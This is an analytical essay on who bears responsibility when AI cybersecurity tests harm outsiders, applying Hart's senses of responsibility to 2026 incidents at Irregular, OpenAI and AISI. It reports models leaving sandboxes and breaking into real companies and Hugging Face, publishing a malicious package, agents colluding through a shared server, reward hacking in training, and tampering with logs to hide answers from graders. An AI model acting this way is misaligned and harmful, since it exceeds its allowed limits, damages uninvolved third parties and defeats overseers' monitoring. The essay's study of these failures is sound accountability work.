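# Who Is Responsible When an AI Test Causes Harm: Labs, Vendors and Evaluators

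## Who takes part in an AI test, and what "responsible" can mean

When an AI model harms outsiders during a test, several organisations may have to answer for the harm, pay for it or prevent it from happening again. A testing incident is harm, or a serious attempt at harm, that reaches people or computer systems outside a test while the test is running. Responsibility for such incidents became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that models had acted against real organisations and people during cybersecurity tests.

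Several parties often work on an AI test. The developer, or lab, trains the model. An evaluation vendor is a contractor that builds or runs test environments for developers. An evaluator is any organisation that runs a test, whether the developer itself, a vendor, a non-profit or a government institute. An affected third party is a person or organisation that the model harmed or targeted, but that had no part in the test and never agreed to it.

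### A test from commission to result

Suppose a developer is a month away from releasing a new model and wants to know whether it can break into a company's network. The answer affects the release because a lab designs its safeguards around what a model can do, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains. The developer has its own test team but also hires a vendor, because a vendor offers more varied environments than one lab could build alone. One such vendor is Irregular, a security company that describes its work in *Addressing Recent Incidents* as stress-testing future models before release, partly through controlled simulations. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the labs that use its tests, so a fault at one vendor can affect the tests of competing labs.

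A government body might have commissioned the test instead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests. Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives independence as one of the main reasons, because an outside tester can check a company's claims without the company's conflict of interest. AISI adds that the science of testing is too young for a test to certify any model as safe. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public testing bodies, has published guidance for outside evaluators that covers the steps of a test in order, from choosing its objectives to designing the protocol and drawing out the model's full ability.

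The vendor can take some tasks from benchmarks, which are collections that researchers publish and anyone may run on any model. Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. In such an exercise, the model is told to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on a target machine, but not how to find it. Anthropic later added benchmarks that measure whether a model can find new software vulnerabilities.

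The vendor builds a sandbox for the task, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching anything outside. It contains the machines of a fictional firm, such as a parcel company, with plausible staff names and internal documents. Realism makes the result more useful, but Anthropic points out that testers commonly include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target gives a model no clear sign that it has left the exercise.

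Someone at the developer then writes the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do and where. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA ask for instructions that state the task's scope and limits. They define an "SI control incident" (SI means super intelligence) as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, whether explicitly or implicitly. Such an incident can happen without affecting any outsider. The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply to hacking tests, where the operator has told the model to attack something. Whether an attack on a real company was uninstructed then depends on the scope stated in the prompt or, if none was stated, on what everyone took for granted. The word "implicitly" seems to cover the second case, but people could still disagree about what the operator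 really asked for.

For a capability test, the developer hands over the model without its safeguards, the filters and monitors that block dangerous uses of a released model. If a filter interrupted the model, a low score would reflect the filter rather than the model's ability. Filters can also fail, and a lab that had tested only the filtered model would not know what the model could do without them. Anthropic calls running without safeguards standard for cybersecurity evaluations. The model usually keeps the safety training that shapes its own behaviour, although Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack it.

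Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests run without an internet connection, and the prompt includes this fact. Other evaluators connect the model on purpose. AISI did so, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), because a human attacker would have the open internet and the agents needed to download tools. Testing a model offline may understate what it could do in the world, but connecting it means relying on it to stay on its target of its own accord. AISI had judged the risk of a model straying acceptable for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

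Once a run starts, the model works alone over many steps, and evaluators repeat the exercise; AISI used 122 runs to compare two simulated networks across seven models. A program can score each run by checking whether the model returned the flag, so a test can produce a result without anyone reading what the model did to get it. Someone is meant to watch the logs, either live or afterwards, but the structure of the test doesn't determine who. Anthropic wrote that both it and its vendor could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. After incidents in two outside tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on scope with its testing partners and what it expects of them on isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. These are broadly the matters two organisations have to settle before a run, and each can assume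 the other has settled them.

### How testing differs from ordinary use

Customers use a released model with its filters on, while evaluators have privileged access. AISI can disable a developer's filters because it is a "trusted testing partner", and the configurations it tested are not on sale. The justification for this access is public safety, which gives evaluators a better excuse than most people who handle dangerous things, and arguably a heavier duty of care.

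With the filters gone, containment has to prevent the harm they would have blocked. Anthropic says that such testing is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which is Australian government guidance, cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. It covers the whole testing harness, meaning the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure that surround the model. Three months after its own incident, AISI (2026) took the same view, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. If that standard is right, an evaluator cannot excuse a breach by saying that the model misbehaved, because the purpose of the test was to find out what the model would do.

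The people at risk also differ. A company that buys an AI product has a contract and someone to complain to. A third party affected by a test has no such contract. It may never have heard of the vendor, and it may not know that the intruder in its system was a model being tested. The contract between developer and vendor gives it little help, because contractual duties extend to outsiders only in very limited cases (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, 2023). The US agencies therefore advise testing organisations to open a channel for reports from affected third parties.

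### The drunken captain

The question "Who was responsible?" can mean several things. In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these meanings by telling the story of a ship's captain. Karin Boxer labels each sense in the story in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. He always maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible, and a storm can be responsible in this causal sense although nobody can blame it or sue it. There were rumours that he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacities needed to be called to account. The courts found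 him criminally responsible for his negligence and, separately, responsible in civil law for the lost lives and property. This is liability, which means that the law can punish him or make him pay compensation. Hart ends by calling the captain morally responsible for the deaths, which is a judgment of blame.

Hart used "role" loosely. Boxer recalls Hart's example of two friends on a mountaineering expedition who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Each has a role-responsibility, even without an office or contract. By the same reasoning, an engineer who tells a colleague "I'll keep an eye on the logs" has taken on a responsibility.

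Porter and colleagues turn Hart's distinctions into conditions that an investigator can check.

- **Cause.** They use a test known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something is a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome and would not have been enough without it. A cause need not be the only one or the main one.
- **Role.** A party can have a task, a moral duty or a legal duty. Whoever assigns it should state it clearly, and the party must be able to carry it out without neglecting its other duties.
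- **Blame.** The party must have caused the outcome, have been able in practice to do otherwise, and have been in a position to foresee the consequences. It must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect of one another.
- **Liability.** This varies with the branch of law. For negligence, a claimant must show that the other side owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers.

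Under this scheme, a party must have caused harm to be blamed or held liable, but causing harm is not enough for either. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) observe an exception in *What's my role?*, which is that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible for harm it did nothing to cause, for example when an employer pays for an employee's wrong.

A model can be responsible in the sense that it caused something or was given a task. Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot bear blame or liability, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person and because a model cannot choose to act differently. The second reason is open to dispute, since Anthropic reported that one of its models broke off an attack after concluding that the target was real, which at least resembles a choice. The legal reason is stronger, and someone whose systems a model has damaged still needs a person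 or organisation to turn to.

Accountability is another sense of responsibility, and people often confuse it with blame. It means being obliged to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A party can be accountable without being to blame, because it may have a good explanation. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats explaining oneself as fundamental to responsibility. For Gardner, responsibility is first of all the ability to answer for oneself by offering a justification (it was the right thing to do) or an excuse (it was wrong, but there was good reason for the state of mind that led to it). Gardner thinks that Hart, like much of the tradition, paid too much attention to blame.

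Responsibility can also look backward or forward. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "What is a person responsible for?" can ask who was at fault for something that has happened, or what a person's duties are, as when a parent is responsible for a child. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, blameworthy or liable for a past event. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure that something happens or does not happen. Role-responsibility is forward-looking when someone takes on a job, and if the job is not done, it becomes evidence of backward-looking responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and AI, covers both in one question: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?"

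Public statements can shift between responsibility for causing harm and responsibility for repairing it. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with the custom of the blameless postmortem, an incident review that looks for causes and remedies without assigning fault. Anthropic thereby accepted a forward-looking duty to repair without saying who was to blame, and the words "as if" suggest that it thought others shared responsibility.

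### One failure, several kinds of responsibility

Suppose the parcel-company test goes wrong. The vendor's engineer has left a route to the internet open for software updates. The vendor has told the developer that the sandbox is sealed, so the prompt states that every machine the model can reach is part of the exercise. The contract provides for "review of logs" but does not name a reviewer. The benchmark's author published the task with a note to run it offline. Unable to find the flag, the model uses the open route to break into a veterinary clinic's booking system, and the clinic loses a week of appointments.

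The model's escape had many causes: the open route, the prompt, the unwatched logs, the published task and the model's own actions. Suppose there had been a second open route, through the developer's remote connection. The vendor and the developer could then each say, truthfully, that closing their own route would have changed nothing. Under the NESS test both would still be causes, because each route was enough to let the model out when combined with the other conditions. Listing the causes therefore does little to settle who was at fault, since the list includes the benchmark's author, who did nothing wrong.

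Knowing each party's role narrows down who could be responsible. The vendor was supposed to isolate the sandbox, and the developer was supposed to write the prompt. Nobody was assigned to watch the logs. Ryan and colleagues treat this as a distinct type of failure, alongside duties that two parties both hold and duties that nobody communicated to the person who held them. Someone still failed to assign the job, most plausibly the managers on both sides who signed the contract.

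Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have checked. The engineer who opened the route and forgot it has a weak excuse. The person who wrote the prompt relied on the vendor's assurance, which is a better excuse the harder it was to verify. If a two-minute connection test would have exposed the open route, not knowing about it is a very weak excuse.

Liability may fall on yet another party. A court could order the vendor to pay for its engineer's negligence even if the company had trained and supervised the engineer properly. The developer might owe the clinic nothing in law but still owe it an explanation, because the model that broke in was the developer's and was running without filters at the developer's request.

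A second lab may also be running tests in the same vendor's environment. It did not contribute to the clinic's loss and has nothing to apologise for. Once it hears of the incident, though, it has a duty to stop and check its own runs. If it carries on and its model gets out by the same route, it will have a much weaker defence than the first lab had. Even in a case this small, the question of who was responsible has no single answer. For any testing incident, we need to ask which party bears which kind of responsibility, and on what grounds.

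## Incident reports: one vendor's test environments and three labs

Something close to the parcel-company case happened more than once in 2026. During hacking exercises built by Irregular, models from competing labs reached the open internet and broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Anthropic disclosed its cases on July 30, OpenAI on August 4 and Meta on August 5. Google, a fourth customer, confirmed its own in September. The companies agree on the outline but differ on how many incidents there were and what went wrong. Anthropic has changed its account since July.

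### How the break-ins came to light

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed an unrelated case in which models in one of its own tests had escaped and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This led Anthropic to begin reviewing the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests two days later. The transcripts record each step a model took. Anthropic saw signs of internet access on the first day and stopped all such testing. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27, it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. At first it reached only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed an intrusion.

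Irregular therefore learned of the fault in its environment from a customer. It then told OpenAI on July 29. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July.

Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and the three incidents occurred in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had used AI agents to search the transcripts, but the agents missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026), Anthropic found that batch in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit evaluator that had agreed to investigate independently. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search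 to about 481 million transcripts. A first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents, in seven runs altogether, and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic found three of the four break-ins within about a day of starting to look, up to three months after they happened, so neither company can easily claim that the evidence was inaccessible. But the January case shows that a lab reporting no further incidents can vouch only for the records it searched.

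### What happened to the affected third parties

Irregular's engineers made up a target company for an exercise, but its name matched the web address of a real company that had no other connection with the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the simulated target without success, then found the real company online and attacked that instead. The model made the same mistake in four separate runs. In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic gave a more serious account of the most aggressive of the four runs, in which it said the model had downloaded the email addresses of all the users, read chat histories and deleted a user account.

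Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it in less than an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages to inspect them, which would explain why the damage was not wider. However, one firm's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database, although it had not sought out that firm. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed.

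The test environment's 24-hour timer shut down the machine that an unreleased research model was targeting. The model looked for another way to the flag, scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It downloaded files and installed a means of remote control. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally cut off its own target. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it entered an outsider's machine, gained administrator rights, changed settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic did not inform the affected party before August, about seven months later.

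OpenAI's case resembles the first of these. OpenAI says that its model exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. It says the affected third parties have been notified, but not who told them or when. Irregular writes that the matching name affected "a few" of its customers and that different models targeted the same domain. Competing labs' models therefore seem to have broken into the same company. Opus 4.7 also found user entries there that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. The company may need logs from several labs to learn whose model did which damage.

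Less is known about Meta's case. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming that one of Meta's models had exploited a security vulnerability at another company. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta did not specify the model, but that the news site The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July. The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* adds that the model changed part of the other company's internal environment.

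Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without taking any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July but felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Anthropic had received similar news within days of Google and published it the same week.

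### Misunderstanding, misconfiguration or oversight

In July, Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding" with its evaluation partner, but in the same report it also called it a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. A misunderstanding would mean that each company had its own idea of how the test was set up and either could have asked, while a misconfiguration would mean that someone meant to close the connection and failed, so the fault would begin with whoever set up the environment. In later posts, Anthropic described a misconfiguration in a third party's environment. OpenAI also uses the word "misconfiguration", and Meta's spokesperson assigned blame most directly, to "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

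Irregular published its own account on a Friday in mid-August. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the post was unsigned. Irregular writes that internet access "was unintentionally made available", a phrase that omits who was responsible. It also argues, as AISI does, that a realistic test sometimes needs internet access, and it promises to document each test's set-up more clearly "to prevent future misunderstandings". Irregular may have run some exercises online by design and others offline, and someone may have confused the two or failed to tell the customer which was which. That is a guess, but it would explain why both words appear in the companies' accounts. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

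Irregular blames "human oversight" for the coincidence of names. It says it normally checks that an invented company does not exist, but this domain was not widely known and the initial review missed it. The excuse is weak, because looking up a web address takes seconds and works just as well for an obscure company.

Irregular and Anthropic also describe the models' instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions in the name-collision exercise included the target's internal addresses, and that some models targeted the real domain anyway, "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic says that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could search for the flag. Both statements can be true, because a prompt can give the target's addresses without saying that other systems are off limits. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 attacked the intended target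 for most of its run, which suggests that Irregular is right about the addresses. The missing limits matter more, and they count against Anthropic at least as much as against Irregular, since Anthropic calls the prompt its own.

The number of incidents is also disputed. Irregular says the labs' disclosures all refer to one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario" and are "not materially separate incidents". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July report, which says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The scenarios shared Irregular's environment and its open connection, so an engineer might reasonably count one fault. But Anthropic's four incidents alone reached at least four organisations, each with its own losses and its own claim to an explanation.

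In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, makes the same objection: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He also complains that the post gives no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no way for an outsider to check its claims. These criticisms seem fair. Woodward is less convincing when he says that Irregular gives three incompatible causes for the name collision: an oversight, an obscure domain, and the chance that someone registers a matching domain after the test has been designed. The first two are compatible, and Irregular offers the third as a general lesson. The Record also writes that Irregular did not say whether affected third parties had been notified. Irregular says twice in the post that they had been, though not when or by whom.

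Irregular's handling of the fourth customer, Google, is more troubling. In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that a spokesperson had declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than the three already known. In its mid-August post, Irregular explained that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had known about its own case since the end of July but had not commented publicly. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, which would justify saying nothing about Google's case but not claiming to have waited for every relevant customer.

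### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure is a fault in how the model tends to behave. Anthropic argued that Claude had been told it had no internet access and so mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. If this is right, the models nearly have an excuse, and the people who arranged the test are responsible.

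Anthropic withdrew the argument on September 9. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said it believed. After a longer analysis, it found two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

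The evidence on Mythos 5 is the most worrying. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each output from the incident separately, without the history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run from two early points with edited evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention this possibility but did not significantly change what it did. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the edited output included a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet.

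Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way, because it recognised that the company was real. When it was questioned at various points in replays, its answers identified the company as real 89% of the time, and 75% of the time they also stated that it had permission to be there. Adding evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions involved reading rather than altering anything. A firm prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero.

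The research model had given Anthropic some "cautious optimism" in July because it was the newest of the three and had stopped by itself. But when the researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have limits. A replay puts a model in the middle of a history that it cannot undo, and other AI models graded most of the answers. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. The September account is also more credible because it is worse for Anthropic than the one it replaced. OpenAI says its model attacked the website "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment", and Irregular says the models "believed they were in simulated environments". Anthropic has taken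 back this kind of claim. OpenAI's and Irregular's statements may be correct, but a model's own commentary would not be enough to establish either one.

Ten days after Anthropic's reversal, Constantin argued that one misconfigured test environment points to a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four labs independently losing control of their models would have been evidence about what models can do. All the cases did involve the open connection. But Irregular says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, so an open connection was not enough to cause an attack. The models also behaved differently in simulated exercises modelled on the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% and 33% for two newer Claude models. Irregular's view that the episode reveals nothing notable about "any specific AI model" may hold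 for the name collision, where several labs' models attacked a poorly protected site, but it does not hold for Mythos 5.

Anthropic chose between two trained versions of Mythos 5 without Irregular's involvement. The first had practised on tasks with a genuine obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded. The second, which had not, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic picked the second, and now calls removing those exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

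### The safeguards that were missing

Anthropic had deliberately switched off its cyber filters, which would have blocked all three incidents it first reported. They would also have blocked the tests themselves, because the opening instructions triggered the filters. The safeguards in the table below could have been in place without defeating the purpose of the tests.

| Missing safeguard | Who could have supplied it | What that party has said |
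|---|---|---|
| A closed internet connection, checked before the run | Irregular, as builder; each lab could have tested it | Irregular: access was open unintentionally. Anthropic: careful checks beforehand would have helped. OpenAI: it will review what it expects of partners on isolation. Meta, quoted by Willison: Irregular misconfigured the test. |
| A fictional name that no real company uses | Irregular | Irregular: human oversight; names need rechecking before each run. |
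| Clear limits on what the model may attack | Anthropic, in its prompts; Irregular, in the design of the exercise | Anthropic: clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Irregular: the instructions gave the target's internal addresses. |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Irregular and the labs | Anthropic: it would have exposed the problem sooner. Irregular: existing tools also flag the attacks that a test is meant to produce. |
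| Thorough review of transcripts and logs afterwards | Irregular and the labs | Anthropic: both sides could have done more. Irregular: it is greatly expanding manual review. |
| A target that stays available, and a working way to give up | Irregular, for the target machine; Anthropic, for the command | Anthropic: an error in its own harness disabled the command. Irregular: no comment on the target that shut down. |
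| A model that stops when its target may be real | The developer | Anthropic: its checks before release gave no warning, and it was wrong to drop the relevant training. |

In security engineering, defence in depth means using several independent protections, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Anthropic had much less of it than the table might suggest. In its August 31 progress report, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment, which another company controlled. It had spent the spring strengthening its security and monitoring, but this work did not cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For the most part, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the event.

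Some of these safeguards would have helped more than others. Anthropic tested a reminder of the exercise's limits by inserting it into replays of the Mythos 5 run, near the points where the model took harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A statement of scope at the start might have kept the model from taking that course, as Anthropic suggested in July, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on one in a run of nearly two thousand actions. Giving the model a way out looks more promising. When the research model was told that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

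Monitoring is harder to judge. Irregular argues that the incidents were difficult to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of turns, in logs already full of simulated attacks. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that solving this problem was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Anthropic's results partly support Irregular's argument. One of Anthropic's own monitors, reading transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about half when the researchers hid it. But Anthropic says that the live monitors it built after the incidents catch this behaviour reliably. It built them within weeks,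 which suggests that low priority had held back such monitoring more than technical difficulty had.

### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Anthropic promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." This commits it to securing every part of its testing, including the parts other companies build, and to checking its vendors more rigorously. It also means Anthropic could not easily blame a similar incident on a vendor's settings.

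In the promise, Anthropic does not admit fault or say that it owes the affected organisations compensation, although it reported working with the two it had reached to repair the damage. Elsewhere in the July report, it makes plainer and more useful admissions that it could have checked the connections, watched the logs and read the transcripts. Being able to act otherwise is one of Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame. However, Anthropic describes most of these omissions as shared with Irregular and does not say whether it should have foreseen the danger.

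In its later posts, Anthropic admits more about its own conduct, acknowledging the single layer of defence, the broken command and the training decision without any "as if". But in the August post, it says its internal security was not a contributing factor, because the incidents took place in a third party's environment. In the September post, it still gives a configuration error in that environment as the proximate cause. Both statements are defensible, but they leave out that Anthropic chose to run models without safeguards in an environment whose isolation it had not adequately checked.

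Meta, by contrast, issued a brief statement naming the vendor as the source of the error. Two days later, in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's own safeguards, containment and detection of unusual behaviour were adequate, and asked how the company governs decisions to reduce a model's guardrails for a test. Blaming the vendor does not answer that last question, because the model and its guardrails were Meta's.

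## Incident reports: a lab's own test and a government institute's test

In the Irregular cases, each lab could point to a vendor that had built the test environment. In two other testing incidents of July 2026, fewer parties might be responsible. OpenAI trained the models, ran the environment and monitored the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. AISI, the British institute, built and ran its own test, but on models that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained. OpenAI and AISI both published long accounts of what went wrong, so it is easier to trace who decided what.

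### OpenAI's test and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It tested two models without their usual filters. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other was a research model that a few employees used internally and that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. OpenAI meant each agent (a running copy of a model with tools) to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. But all the agents could reach the same internal server to fetch the software packages they needed. That server ran Artifactory, a JFrog product.

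OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, Artifactory, and reached the public internet on July 8. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and combined these with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines. The research model did most of this. Agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored stolen credentials and tools in a stranger's account at a storage service.

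Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and made it public on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity in the company's research systems, which seemed unrelated. A day later, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the material OpenAI's agents had stored. When they called Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, ten days after its agents first took secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

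### What OpenAI knew before July 8

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which the tasks could not be solved, the models kept going for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. OpenAI's own chronology makes it hard to accept that this was unexpected.

On May 8, during training, an agent received a task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach them by attacking Artifactory, but failed. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, until the server became a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

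On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. They found that its agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the server down, and responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and shortly after midnight agents were on the internet again.

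Porter and colleagues hold that a party can be blamed only if it was in a position to foresee the consequences. OpenAI could not have foreseen the particular flaw that let the agents out in July, since nobody knew of it. But it had already seen its agents attack the same server, coordinate through it and use it to reach the internet, so the company could have foreseen that another flaw might let them out.

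A better excuse is that the knowledge was scattered. OpenAI writes that the significance of the messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". A leader whom nobody told has some excuse, but the company has much less, because it decided who would hear about such things and who could stop a test. It now promises to set triggers for escalation and clarify who may pause or end a run, which suggests that the on-call staff in June had little guidance.

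The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report lacked self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture. The complaint seems right. OpenAI reconstructs the agents' route almost minute by minute, but it gives the June advice one sentence and does not explain why the tests resumed on July 7. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handled them.

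OpenAI also lists measures that would have helped. It already used automatic monitors to read models' written reasoning, mostly when its employees used models for coding, but had not extended them to research workloads in the same way. It says the monitors it runs now would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In early experiments, the instructions and software around its commercial coding agent reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99 percent. OpenAI mentions this partly to reassure customers. The result is also evidence against OpenAI, because it already had instructions to stay within bounds, and such instructions, unlike filters, need not stop a model from attempting the task.

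### The part played by ExploitGym

The agents cheated most on tasks they could not do. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI gave them more room to reason, and in some runs it gave them far more than its customers can use.

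A task that no model has solved may just be very hard. But a model can sometimes produce the right answer by an unintended route, so more than 198 tasks could be impossible to solve as intended. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reportedly estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited through the intended vulnerability.

The benchmark's authors therefore contributed to the outcome, but it is harder to blame them because they had warned that some tasks might be impossible. That warning leaves OpenAI with less of an excuse. OpenAI had run the benchmark many times and could have checked which tasks had never been solved. It could then have removed those tasks or let an agent report a task as broken without penalty. The authors would be easier to blame if they kept distributing the same tasks now, without marking the doubtful ones, to people who may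 not have read OpenAI's report.

Impossible tasks also don't explain why the agents reacted as they did, since a model could simply give up. OpenAI looked back through the research model's training and found that it had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles instead of giving up. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. As training went on, agents cheated like this more often and probed the surrounding systems more. During the tests, some models also tried to tamper with their outputs and logs to hide from the automatic grader where an answer had come from. OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. All of this behavior traces back to training, which OpenAI alone carried out.

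### How the agents behaved towards one another

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' conduct on terms it set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, covers a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on their message board. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have reached alone.

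The number of agents matters when judging the test's design. One agent found 14 working credentials on July 10 and posted them for the rest, and others repeated a technique that one of them had worked out. An estimate of the danger based on what one agent can do in one sandbox would have missed this. But OpenAI had trained the research model for collaboration and had given many sandboxes the same password to the same server. That password let the agents start the message board without an exploit.

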